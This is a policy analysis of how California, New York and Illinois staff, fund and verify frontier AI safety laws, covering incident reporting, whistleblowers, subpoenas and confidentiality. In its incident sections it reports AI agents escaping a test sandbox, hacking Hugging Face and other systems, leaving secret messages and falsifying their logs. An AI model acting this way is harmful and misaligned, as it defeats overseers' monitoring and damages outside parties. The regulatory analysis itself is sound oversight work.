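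The size of the new office's staff will depend partly on DFS and partly on the state budget, but taxpayers should not have to pay for it, because large developers share the office's operating expenses. If DFS hired 20 people at the California Department of Justice's cost of $275,000 each, the office would cost $5.5 million a year. If six companies split that equally, each would pay about $917,000, or less than 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that the law counts as large. New York can therefore afford a much bigger team than California's without noticeably burdening the companies.

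Illinois, like California, gave most of the work to its emergency management agency. The agency has had nuclear safety specialists on staff since it absorbed the state's Department of Nuclear Safety in 2003, so it has experience using scientists to monitor an industry that the federal government mostly regulates. Outside auditors will do much of the checking, but the agency will still need people who can read the auditors' redacted reports critically.

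### Competing with the companies

Most of the people best able to judge a frontier model's safety tests could get a job running them. In 2025, leading AI companies were already advertising base salaries of more than $300,000 for research engineers, plus stock. Cal OES's entire budget per position is about $309,000. If two-thirds of that went to salary, the employee would earn about $206,000, which is a very good salary in Sacramento but well below what a frontier developer would offer the same person in San Francisco.

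Besides pay, civil service rules are an obstacle to hiring. California's constitution requires the state to fill civil service jobs on merit, through competitive examinations. Each job belongs to a class with set qualifications and a set pay range, and most technical staff fall under broad classes such as Information Technology Specialist. California has good reason to keep these rules, which protect the public from patronage, but they are poorly suited to a field in which a 27-year-old without a doctorate may be one of the best people in the country at testing models for deception. To hire that person, a manager has to find a suitable class, get the candidate through the examination and stay within the pay range, while a company can make an offer in days.

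Conflict-of-interest rules make it harder to recruit from AI developers. A California official may not take part in a government decision that could materially affect the official's own finances. Engineers who leave a developer often keep stock worth far more than a state salary, and stock in a private company can be hard to sell. While they held it, the state could hire them only for work that didn't affect their old employer or, arguably, its competitors. Very little work would qualify because the industry is so small.

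Some people accept less money for public work, perhaps because they believe in it, want a say in how the law develops, or expect the experience to help them later. A state that needs ten specialists can look for ten such people, which is easier than matching market pay for hundreds. But a team of ten loses much of its knowledge whenever two members leave.

### What the national institutes have

The British government committed £100 million in 2023 to the task force that became its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models and studies their risks. By 2025, the institute had more than 100 technical staff and advertised senior technical jobs at up to £145,000, including an allowance on top of normal civil service salaries. Companies offered more, but the institute still recruited researchers from leading AI companies. This is probably the best evidence that a government can build a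 strong team if it makes exceptions to its pay rules and gives people interesting work.

The American equivalent, the US AI Safety Institute, started much smaller. Congress provided up to $10 million for it in 2024, about three and a half times California's combined request of $2.8 million for SB 53. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025.

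The budgets cover different work, because neither institute enforces a law and California's agencies don't test models. But they give an idea of what it costs to develop independent technical judgment. On those figures, California has paid for people to receive reports and bring cases but has hardly begun to pay for testing.

The federal government has also lost some of its expertise. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), a commentary from October, calls for the government to start rebuilding its expertise immediately. Such losses could help states, because former federal specialists may be willing to work for them. Rob Reich of Stanford, a former adviser to the institute, has since advised California. But the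 losses could also hurt states with few testers of their own, which depend on the federal center for technical help and get less if it is short of people.

### Would fees pay for a larger team?

Other state programs give some evidence of how well fees like those in New York and Illinois work, which depends a lot on how the state sets them.

California charges a fixed fee, now $31.19, on each gun purchase to help pay for firearms regulation. Fee revenue reached $43 million in 2020–21 during a surge in gun sales, but the state now expects only about $32 million a year. The Bureau of Firearms' budget grew from $26.6 million in 2016–17 to $70.4 million in 2025–26. The main fee account is close to insolvency, and the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review reported a projection that general tax revenue would cover two-thirds of the bureau's budget in 2026–27. A fixed fee per model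 release would likewise be a poor way to fund AI oversight, because neither the fee nor the number of releases would necessarily keep up with the agency's work.

New York's approach is closer to the surcharge that pays for 911. California sets its surcharge by dividing approved 911 spending by the number of phone lines, capped at 80 cents a month per line. The charge is now 41 cents, which the state expects to raise $215 million in 2026–27. The money has kept coming even though the state's digital 911 system is years late. Such a steady income could let a regulator offer permanent jobs, but it also gives the agency less reason to control its costs, so developers in New York will have a fair interest in how DFS spends their money.

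The DFS office will have far fewer payers than the 911 system. If six companies share its costs equally and one leaves New York, each of the other five will owe 20% more. A company could also contest its bill in court, which would leave a large part of the office's income uncertain until the case ended. DFS does have experience with this kind of funding, because it already covers most of its costs by charging the banks and insurers it regulates.

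New programs funded by fees also need money before the fees arrive. California's privacy agency collects registration fees from data brokers every January, but the state's financial year begins in July. In May 2026, the California Department of Finance asked lawmakers to allow loans of up to $1 million to fund the registry for six months. An office that has to hire specialists before it sends its first bills will need a similar loan.

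California could easily afford more staff without a fee. The California Senate Republican Caucus' *2026-27 Enacted Budget* says AI-related taxes have shored up the state's finances, and it expects general tax revenue to be $18 billion higher over three years than the governor projected in January. The $2.8 million for SB 53 is about $1 of every $89,000 in the year's general spending. The caucus warns that the boom is encouraging spending the state can't sustain, which is a good argument against large permanent programs but hardly applies to hiring a few more analysts.

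California has also considered making AI companies contribute more. In May 2026, Newsom ordered officials to recommend changes to the industry's incentives, possibly including a program to redirect part of AI companies' revenue. According to *What's new in California's response to AI workforce disruption*, by the law firm Reed Smith, this could lead to a state levy. But the uses mentioned are beneficial AI deployments and computing power for public-interest research, so the money would not necessarily go to supervision.

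### Borrowing people

A state can also borrow expertise. Federal law allows federal agencies, states and universities to lend each other staff, typically for up to two years, while the lender keeps the person's job open. Fellowships are similar. Both avoid some of the delays of civil service hiring and bring in people who would never apply for a permanent state job. They suit a defined project, such as designing an incident report form that collects the information an engineer would want. They work less well for supervising a company over many years, because temporary staff may leave soon after learning how the company works.

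California already gets help from universities. Most of the researchers who wrote the 2025 report with Bommasani and colleagues worked at Stanford or Berkeley. SB 53 also calls for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the state would prefer to house at the University of California. With enough hardware, academics could run tests that a state agency could not. So far there is only a deadline for a plan, which the legislature should receive by January 1, 2027, according to the California Government Operations Agency's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, an entry in the state's register of required reports. Many academics rely on AI companies for research funding or access to models, so the state would have to check them for conflicts of interest too.

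Outside advisers can work fast. On September 18, 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Two months later, the state published recommendations that drew on four outside experts: Reich, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, the former White House science official Alondra Nelson and the former technology executive Jason Goldman. This is good evidence that prominent people will help a state write policy, but much weaker evidence that they would read quarterly risk summaries or be available day to day. California is also setting up a system of private verifiers, which could take on some of the technical work.

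### Advisers who join the companies

The same small group of people advises governments and works for AI companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led California's working group, also contributed to the guide that Ziosi and colleagues published in November 2026. By then, Cuéllar had moved to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of the guide's five advisers, had moved to OpenAI. The guide discloses both moves and notes that each worked on it before changing jobs. Of its 13 writers, one went to a frontier developer and another, Chen, went to Cal OES.

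None of this shows that anyone softened their advice, and the numbers are very small. But an adviser who might want a job at a developer next year has some reason not to recommend rules that the developer would hate. Moves between government and companies also have benefits. A company that employs someone who helped design a law is more likely to understand its purpose, and a state gains at least as much when it hires someone who knows the companies. A total ban on such moves would probably make recruitment harder, since the prospect of a better-paid job later is one of the few advantages a state can offer. Disclosure and a waiting period before a former official may deal with the old agency would hinder recruitment less, although neither removes the incentive entirely.

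### The cost of more ambitious powers

California may soon give its agencies far harder work. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes the November recommendations, under which the state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Companies would also have to report more kinds of incidents. The announcement refers to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. Few of those would count as critical safety incidents now, so broader reporting could give Cal OES dozens of technical investigations where it now expects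 almost none.

States would need a different kind of staff to use these powers. An official who orders a shutdown has to be confident that the danger is real, because a mistaken order could cut off hospitals and businesses that rely on the model. To cap recursive self-improvement, staff would have to work out how much of a company's research its models are doing, which the companies themselves find hard to measure.

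In January 2026, California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) assessed a similar plan, a proposed ballot initiative to create a seven-member AI safety commission. The commission would have certified companies' safety plans every year, reviewed planned increases in capability, carried out audits and issued emergency orders. The office and the state's finance director estimated that it would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, partly because it would need to hire and retain AI experts. Even $20 million would be about seven times the funding requested for SB 53.

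Companies would have covered most of the commission's costs through registration fees, penalties and yearly charges of up to 0.5% of their California revenue. At the full rate, a developer with $4 billion in California revenue would owe $20 million, which alone would pay for the cheapest version of the commission. The initiative would also have let the state advance up to $10 million to start the commission. The office stressed that its estimate was uncertain, partly because nobody knew how many companies the commission would regulate or how much of the measure would survive in court.

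Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Hiring will take longer. If lawmakers fund the new positions through the ordinary budget, agencies will get the money in July 2027 at the earliest and will then have to fill the positions.

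## What do states learn about the companies, and can they check it?

States get nearly everything they receive about frontier models from reports written by the developers, who know much more than they have to report. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during an internal test, and California officials concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell them about the break-in.

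### Published frameworks and transparency reports

State officials can read a company's framework and transparency reports, but these are public and contain mostly summaries. SB 53 doesn't require a company to publish the test questions, the model's answers or the runs that went badly. A company can therefore report that a model fell short of a dangerous level of biological skill without giving an expert enough detail to judge whether the test was too easy. Some subjects are also missing. According to CalMatters (2025), critics complained that the definition of catastrophic risk leaves out environmental damage, disinformation and discrimination.

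The main legal safeguard is SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how a company carries out its framework (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. To prove a violation, the attorney general would usually need the company's internal records. Without them, the best check is to compare the company's published documents with each other, which takes little effort and which outsiders can also do.

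The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged at least twice in 2026 that OpenAI had broken its safety commitments. In February, it alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's framework promised. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53." The dispute was partly about wording, because OpenAI read its framework as requiring those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. In September, the group alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publish, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The September allegation should be easier to settle, because an official can check whether a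 document was published without interpreting an ambiguous promise.

In 2025, a team that included Bommasani used only public evidence to score 16 AI companies on how well they had kept their voluntary commitments to the White House. The average score was 53% overall and 17% on protecting model weights, although a company may protect its weights well and say little about it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels.

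Neither group measured compliance with SB 53. The law lets a company rewrite its framework, so a company can weaken a promise without breaking the law. At a hearing in August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

### The Cal OES portal

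Companies send the state everything else that SB 53 requires through an online portal. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, in the California Cybersecurity Integration Center section, links to the portal. Developers and members of the public can use it to report critical safety incidents, and developers can also submit their summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use.

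Cal OES has not published how many submissions it has received. The state's register of required reports, in its entry *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, shows no filing before the first annual incident report in January. SB 53 does not require Cal OES to publish how many companies have sent summaries of internal risk, so the public may never learn whether a large developer did not send one.

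The internal summaries should be the most useful thing the state receives, because the models that caused trouble in 2026 were mostly experimental and unreleased. But the developer chooses what to assess and how deeply, and it sends the state only a summary. Any escape that its monitoring missed will be absent from that summary. Cal OES can't make the company answer follow-up questions. The summaries are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's summaries mentioned any warning signs before July.

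Reports from the public could in principle fill some of these gaps, since the victim of an attack has no reason to play it down. Hugging Face, which runs a popular platform for sharing AI models and tools, detected and stopped the attack by OpenAI's models. It announced the intrusion on July 16, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. If Hugging Face had used the portal that day, it could have described an attack by AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) but probably could not have told Cal OES whose agents they were. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research organization GovAI, recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, which would make victims' reports much more useful.

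### The summer's incidents and the legal definition

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had turned off the safeguards that normally stop them from attacking computer systems. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part, according to an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups.

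Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their own models had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the takeover of a German website in May. OpenAI later disclosed six more incidents, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*.

SB 53, in the text reproduced by AGORA, defines a critical safety incident in four alternative ways. The July attack fits them as follows:

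| A critical safety incident is | The July attack |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to, modification of or theft of model weights, resulting in death or bodily injury | No public report of stolen weights or injuries |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | An autonomous cyberattack is the right kind of conduct, but there is no sign of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage |
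| Loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but there is no public report of injuries |
| A model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The $1 billion threshold is even harder to meet than it looks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that a fall in a company's share price doesn't count toward it. An attack could therefore reduce the victim's market value by billions of dollars and still not qualify.

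The case for reporting is strongest under the deception test. METR found that the agents had left each other secret messages and falsified parts of their own activity logs. Falsifying logs is a deceptive technique that makes a developer's monitoring less reliable. SB 53's exclusion covers only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", and KQED reported that it expressly covers the kind OpenAI was running. But OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill, not to find out whether the agents would falsify their logs.

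The remaining question would be whether the episode demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents jointly attacked another company, and OpenAI did not notice until the victim contacted it. That seems like fairly strong evidence of higher risk. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to get test answers, caused limited damage and would have behaved differently with their normal safeguards on. A court could reasonably accept either argument.

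Cal OES decided that the attack wasn't reportable. According to Mission Local, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told legislators on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold". Snow testified before the evidence about falsified logs became public in late August, when METR and Redwood Research published their findings. Cal OES still defended its narrow reading of SB 53 in September, when a spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That principle is sensible, but it doesn't explain why this incident wasn't reportable.

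From what is publicly known, the other incidents are even less likely to qualify, because none appears to have injured anyone. The New York and Illinois laws would have the same gap, since their definitions are nearly identical. New York's original bill would probably have covered the July attack, because it counted a critical failure of a developer's technical controls as an incident. State senator Scott Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered it too.

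### Why officials want a wider definition

Without a reporting duty, the state learned only what OpenAI chose to reveal. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate, which SB 53 did not require. But it restricted them to activity during the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had detected irregular behavior in May. The two groups also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem, which are probably the first things a regulator would want to know.

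Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) directed officials to study a definition that would include "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The order cites AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. In November, officials recommended broader reporting, and the governor warned in an announcement that dangerous incidents could otherwise become more frequent. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, has also asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

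A wider definition could have given the state an earlier warning. If OpenAI had recognized the irregular behavior in May as a loss of control, a 15-day deadline would have required a report by mid-June, several weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI might well not have recognized it. The deadline starts when the company discovers an incident, so a company with poor monitoring can report late without breaking the rule. METR has testified to Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

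GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also wants governments to require independent investigations of serious cases, specify what data developers must preserve, and check that companies fix the problems. The data requirement seems particularly important when a model can alter its own logs. GovAI suggests a pilot "safe harbor" that would give companies some legal protection for reporting early and candidly. This would encourage reporting, but the attorney general might then be unable to penalize a company for a failure it had reported.

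More reports would also mean more work for Cal OES. California's attorney general says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the other five leading developers had similar records, and a new definition covered all these events, Cal OES would have nearly 500 reports to read. Many would probably be trivial, such as an agent opening a website it was not supposed to visit. Ziosi and colleagues count the sorting of incident reports among the choices that will shape how well SB 53 works. With two staff positions, Cal OES would need either a fairly narrow definition or a quick way to set most reports aside.

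Wiener told KQED that the law was still strong but that lawmakers would have to keep working on it as AI changed. The governor's office similarly told Mission Local that SB 53 was meant to be updated as threats evolved.

### Employees who speak up

An employee could have warned the state in May without waiting for the company to decide that an incident had occurred. Employees of leading AI companies do seem willing to speak publicly, and more than 1,000 of them signed a letter in 2026 calling for slower development. But reporting an employer alone is much riskier than signing a letter with many others.

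Critics say SB 53 protects whistleblowers less than its supporters advertised. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The final law covers only employees with safety duties, so a researcher who monitors test models' logs would probably qualify, but a software engineer on another team who came across the same logs might not.

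The engineer would still have some protection under California's general whistleblower law, which covers employees in any job who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of the law. But unlike SB 53, it doesn't cover reports of a serious danger when the company has broken no rule. That gap matters a lot for frontier AI because few rules apply to it. In May, an engineer outside the safety team might have had a worrying pattern to report but no clear violation.

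In response to criticism of the final bill, Wiener told KQED that the negotiators had worked hard to produce a bill that was "meaningful and impactful" and that Newsom would sign. Since Newsom had vetoed its predecessor, that is a fair defense of passing SB 53. But it does not show that Newsom would have vetoed the bill if it had protected contractors or more employees.

*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research institute LawAI, identifies two further weaknesses. First, the penalty for retaliating against a whistleblower is only $10,000 per violation, or 0.002% of the minimum revenue for a developer to count as "large". A fired employee can also sue, which may worry a company more. Second, a warning may not lead to any action, because Cal OES has no clear power to order changes and the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in unless the company has broken the law.

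### Subpoenas and the suit against OpenAI

The attorney general can issue a subpoena, a legal order to provide documents or testimony, under general state law without relying on SB 53. The state chooses the questions, and a subpoena is its only way to get information that does not depend on a company or an employee deciding to come forward.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation after the July attack and sued OpenAI in November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked a database of widely used software code and foreign government databases containing health information, and gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. OpenAI told Bonta's office about more than 80 losses of control, far more than the number of incidents it had described publicly, though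 the two counts may use different definitions. If the figure is accurate, investigators learned more about the scale of the problem from this one admission than from all of OpenAI's public disclosures.

However, they did not get much detail. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to describe all the incidents it knew about. These are one side's allegations in a case that has barely started. A company may have legitimate reasons to resist parts of a broad subpoena, such as legal privilege or the risk of exposing weaknesses it hasn't fixed. Even so, four months after the attack, the subpoenas, which are the state's strongest tool for getting information, had not produced a full list of incidents.

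California's lawsuit may give the state a way to check what a company says. Once a case is under way, each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can penalize a party that refuses. But this process often takes a year or more and many lawyers. The complaint lists eight lawyers besides Attorney General Rob Bonta, as many people as the California Department of Justice requested for all its work on SB 53.

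The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that its testing endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet. Neither argument requires the attack to have been a critical safety incident. Older, general laws can therefore give a state access to information that its AI law does not, but only after something has gone wrong badly enough to justify an investigation.

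### What the federal government sees

Federal officials have their own sources of information about the companies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation does voluntary testing, and *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the White House has worked with companies on safety measures that it has kept secret. Members of Congress criticized the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". They also demanded key records about the July attack from OpenAI, but "to little avail", according to Mission Local.

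The federal task force's October order to report rogue behavior is much broader on paper than California's rule, because it applies even when no one is killed or injured. If companies comply, the federal government should learn of escapes that no state hears about, but it has not shown how it would check the reports or penalize a company that left something out.

States have no right to see what federal agencies learn from testing AI models. Cal OES can share its incident reports with federal agencies, but SB 53 cannot require those agencies to send anything back. A transparency report may tell a state official that federal experts tested a model, but not which tests they ran, how long they had or what worried them. There are good reasons to limit who sees a detailed account of how a model can help with an attack, but states could use less sensitive facts, such as whether the federal testers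 had enough time or whether the company had told them about earlier escapes.

OpenAI notified the European Union's authorities about the attack on Hugging Face, according to GovAI. The company also told reporters it had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities. California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, had no legal right to a report under Cal OES's reading of SB 53.

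## Can states keep AI safety information confidential?

When a developer describes a flaw in its safeguards to California, it creates a document that hackers, competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers would want to read. Suppose a company discovers that its monitoring misses AI agents when they split a forbidden task among dozens of accounts. The company will probably describe the problem more candidly if it expects the state to keep the report secret. But if the report is secret, voters can't find out whether officials understood the warning or acted on it.

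*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside reviews of AI companies, argues that key safety details should often remain confidential, and that interpreting them takes expert judgment. California lawmakers made a similar choice late in the drafting of SB 53. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they dropped from the bill a requirement that companies publish their assessments of the risks from using models internally, and had companies send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) instead. The change probably made companies more willing to write frankly, but it left the public with much less information about unreleased models.

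### Public records laws and their exemptions

Under a state public records law, anyone can ask an agency for a document without giving a reason. The agency has to hand it over unless an exemption applies, and the requester can sue if it refuses. In California, the agency then has to justify its refusal to a judge, and it pays the requester's legal fees if it loses. The state constitution also requires lawmakers to justify any new limit on access. The California Legislature justified the limit in SB 53 by saying that releasing the documents it covers could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident".

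The three exemptions use similar words:

- SB 53 provides that incident reports, assessments of risk from internal use and covered employees' reports "are exempt from the California Public Records Act".
- The amended RAISE Act, in the New York Legislature's *S. 8828*, makes incident reports and internal-use assessments "exempt from disclosure under article six of the public officers law", which is New York's records law.
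- SB 315, from the Illinois General Assembly, lists records that are "exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act", the state's own law of that name. The list adds unredacted audit reports and auditors' notes.

New York and Illinois both seem to have made drafting mistakes in their exemptions. New York's covers internal-use assessments "pursuant to" section 1421, but companies submit them under section 1422. Illinois's exemption for employees' reports cites section 30, but the whistleblower rules are in section 20. A journalist could argue that neither exemption applies. Courts often correct obvious mistakes, and other exemptions would probably protect much of the same material. But companies have to apply for New York's general exemption for commercial records, as *Memo of Support* (2024) explains. Reinvent Albany, the watchdog group that published it, was backing a bill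 to make companies reapply at least every three years.

The exemptions protect the reports, but it is much less clear that they protect the agency's other records about them. A reporter could ask Cal OES how many summaries it has received, which companies sent them, and how long the staff took to read them. Cal OES might refuse, but it would need another legal ground. The answers could show whether the agency is doing its job without revealing how to defeat a model's safeguards.

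### Redactions and originals

A company may redact its published documents where "necessary" to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information. No official has to approve the redactions. *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), a guide by the law firm ZwillGen, warns companies against redacting so much that the disclosure loses its value. An attorney general might argue that such a document doesn't comply with the law.

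The company must keep the unredacted information for five years, so a later subpoena could still obtain it. Five years may be too short. Suppose a company publishes a redacted report with a new model in January 2027, and customers use the model until January 2034. If the five years run from publication, which the laws don't specify, the company could destroy the original in 2032 while customers were still using the model. The New York Legislature's earlier bill, *A. 6453*, would have made the company keep its full safety protocol until 2039, five years after the model's retirement. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed but the governor vetoed, would have let the attorney general read unredacted audit reports on request.

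Illinois requires the longer period only for audit reports. Although the state can request only redacted copies, its records exemption mentions unredacted ones "in the possession of" the state. Lawmakers may have expected officials to obtain some of them in other ways, such as through a lawsuit.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annual summary of incidents | January 2027 | January 2028 | By January 2029 |
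| Public list of large developers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who may receive incident reports from the state | Governor, legislature, federal government, "appropriate state agencies" | Other governmental entities | Governor, legislature, federal government, appropriate Illinois agencies |
| Express power to pass on internal-use summaries | No | Yes | No |

### Anonymity among six companies

Cal OES's first annual summary to the legislature and the governor, due in January, must contain "anonymized and aggregated" information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. It must leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger safety or security. The records exemption doesn't cover the summary, so the public should be able to read it.

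It is hard to keep six companies anonymous. Suppose companies A to F are the only ones that report, and the summary gives a total of four incidents. Company A filed one report, so it knows that its five rivals filed three. To reassure customers, B, C and D each announce that they had no incidents. Company A can then infer that E and F filed all three. If E admits to one, F must have had two, even though neither F nor Cal OES has disclosed this. Reports from smaller developers or the public would add some doubt, but probably not much.

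A description can identify a company even more easily than a total can. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal, linked to OpenAI. If California's definition had covered the breach, a line about "a June intrusion into a foreign health system" would have identified OpenAI to anyone who followed the news.

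Statistical agencies usually deal with this problem by hiding small numbers. The federal Medicare agency, for example, doesn't let researchers publish counts of one to ten patients. Under that rule, Cal OES's summary might contain no numbers. NASA's confidential aviation reporting system can publish much more detail because it receives roughly 100,000 reports a year from a very large group of pilots and other workers.

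*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) treats the anonymity of reporters as one of seven choices in designing a reporting system. Anonymity matters most when reporting is voluntary and people would otherwise keep quiet. Frontier developers have to report, so a state could reasonably name the company after a delay and withhold only the technical details. However, the prospect of being named would give the company another reason to decide that a borderline event doesn't meet the definition of a reportable incident.

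Employees have more to lose from exposure than companies do. SB 53 requires the attorney general to protect employees' confidentiality in a separate annual summary of their reports, but even "one concern about biological testing" could identify someone on a team of five. The law also lets officials forward employees' reports to other parts of government. They must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, but the list doesn't include the risk of identifying the employee.

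### Trade secrets and compensation

A state that publishes a company's trade secrets may have to compensate the company. The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data before it could sell its pesticides. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that disclosing them can be a "taking", for which the Constitution requires compensation.

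The result depended largely on what the government had promised when Monsanto submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978, federal law protected data that a company had marked as trade secrets, so disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. After 1978, Monsanto knew the EPA could disclose much of its data and submitted it anyway in return for permission to sell, so it could not claim a taking. By the same logic, California could more safely require publication of future summaries than release those that companies filed in 2026, when SB 53 exempted the summaries from disclosure.

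Even a rule for future summaries would carry some risk. In 2002, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. In 2015, the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special government benefit for which a company could fairly be asked to give up property in exchange. An AI developer would argue the same about permission to sell access to a model.

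For now such a claim would be hard to bring, because a company can redact its own trade secrets. Disputes are more likely over what counts as a trade secret. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that SB 53 covers information that companies have traditionally kept internal, such as risk assessments and mitigation plans. A trade secret generally has to be valuable because competitors don't know it. An original testing method could easily qualify, but the mere fact that a model escaped from a test probably wouldn't. A detailed list of failed safeguards might, since it could help competitors avoid the same mistakes. Companies may also challenge compelled publication on free speech grounds.

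### Lawsuits and sharing

A newspaper can sue an agency to release a document, and in California the developer can sue to prevent the release. An exemption from public records law also doesn't automatically block a subpoena. If a model damaged a hospital's systems, the hospital could sue the developer and subpoena Cal OES's copy of the incident report, though a judge might let only the hospital's lawyers and experts see it. When the attorney general sues a developer, the court file is public by default, so either side would have to ask the judge to seal sensitive evidence.

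When a state shares a report, the recipient's copy is subject to different disclosure rules. A federal agency that receives a report from Cal OES has to apply the federal records law, which has its own exemption for confidential business information. New York extends its exemption to reports that DFS forwards, but the state can't bind the federal government or another state.

The states' sharing rules also differ. DFS could send California a worrying summary of internal risk, but Cal OES has no express power to send DFS a similar summary. Even for incident reports, it is unclear whether "appropriate state agencies" in SB 53 includes agencies in other states. The three states could agree in writing on how to protect shared documents, but California and Illinois may need to amend their laws first.

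### Can state computers protect the documents?

Some of the offices that receive these reports have failed to protect sensitive data before. In June 2022, the California Department of Justice exposed personal details of about 192,000 people who had applied for concealed-carry permits. Outside investigators found no malicious intent and blamed poor training and oversight. In Illinois, the attorney general's office will receive incident reports under SB 315. A state audit published in February 2021 warned of weak cybersecurity at that office, and ransomware attackers broke into its network two months later.

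California's wider record on information security is also worrying. In a 2015 survey by the California State Auditor, 73 of 77 agencies said they did not fully comply with the state's security standards. The survey is old, but the auditor still listed information security as a high-risk issue in 2023. Cal OES describes its reporting portal as secure, and its cybersecurity center probably has better defenses than most state offices. No breach of the portal appears to have been publicly reported.

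If six companies send quarterly summaries to all three states, the states will receive 72 a year and store them in at least three systems. Hackers can also steal the same information, in more detail, from the companies. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023. State copies therefore add to an existing risk, and how much depends on what they contain. A summary stating that monitoring missed three of 40 escape attempts is of limited use to an attacker, but the instructions that produced those three escapes could be very useful.

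States could sensibly store the conclusions and read the methods at the company's offices. Illinois already lets developers require auditors to work this way. But officials could not then easily compare this year's test with last year's or show a test to an outside expert. States could store the documents they have to keep on computers with no internet connection and delete old files on a schedule.

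Security will matter more if California adopts its governor's November recommendations, under which companies would develop verified protocols for shutting down their models. If the state kept copies of these protocols, an attacker who stole one might learn which shutdown step to block.

### Classified findings

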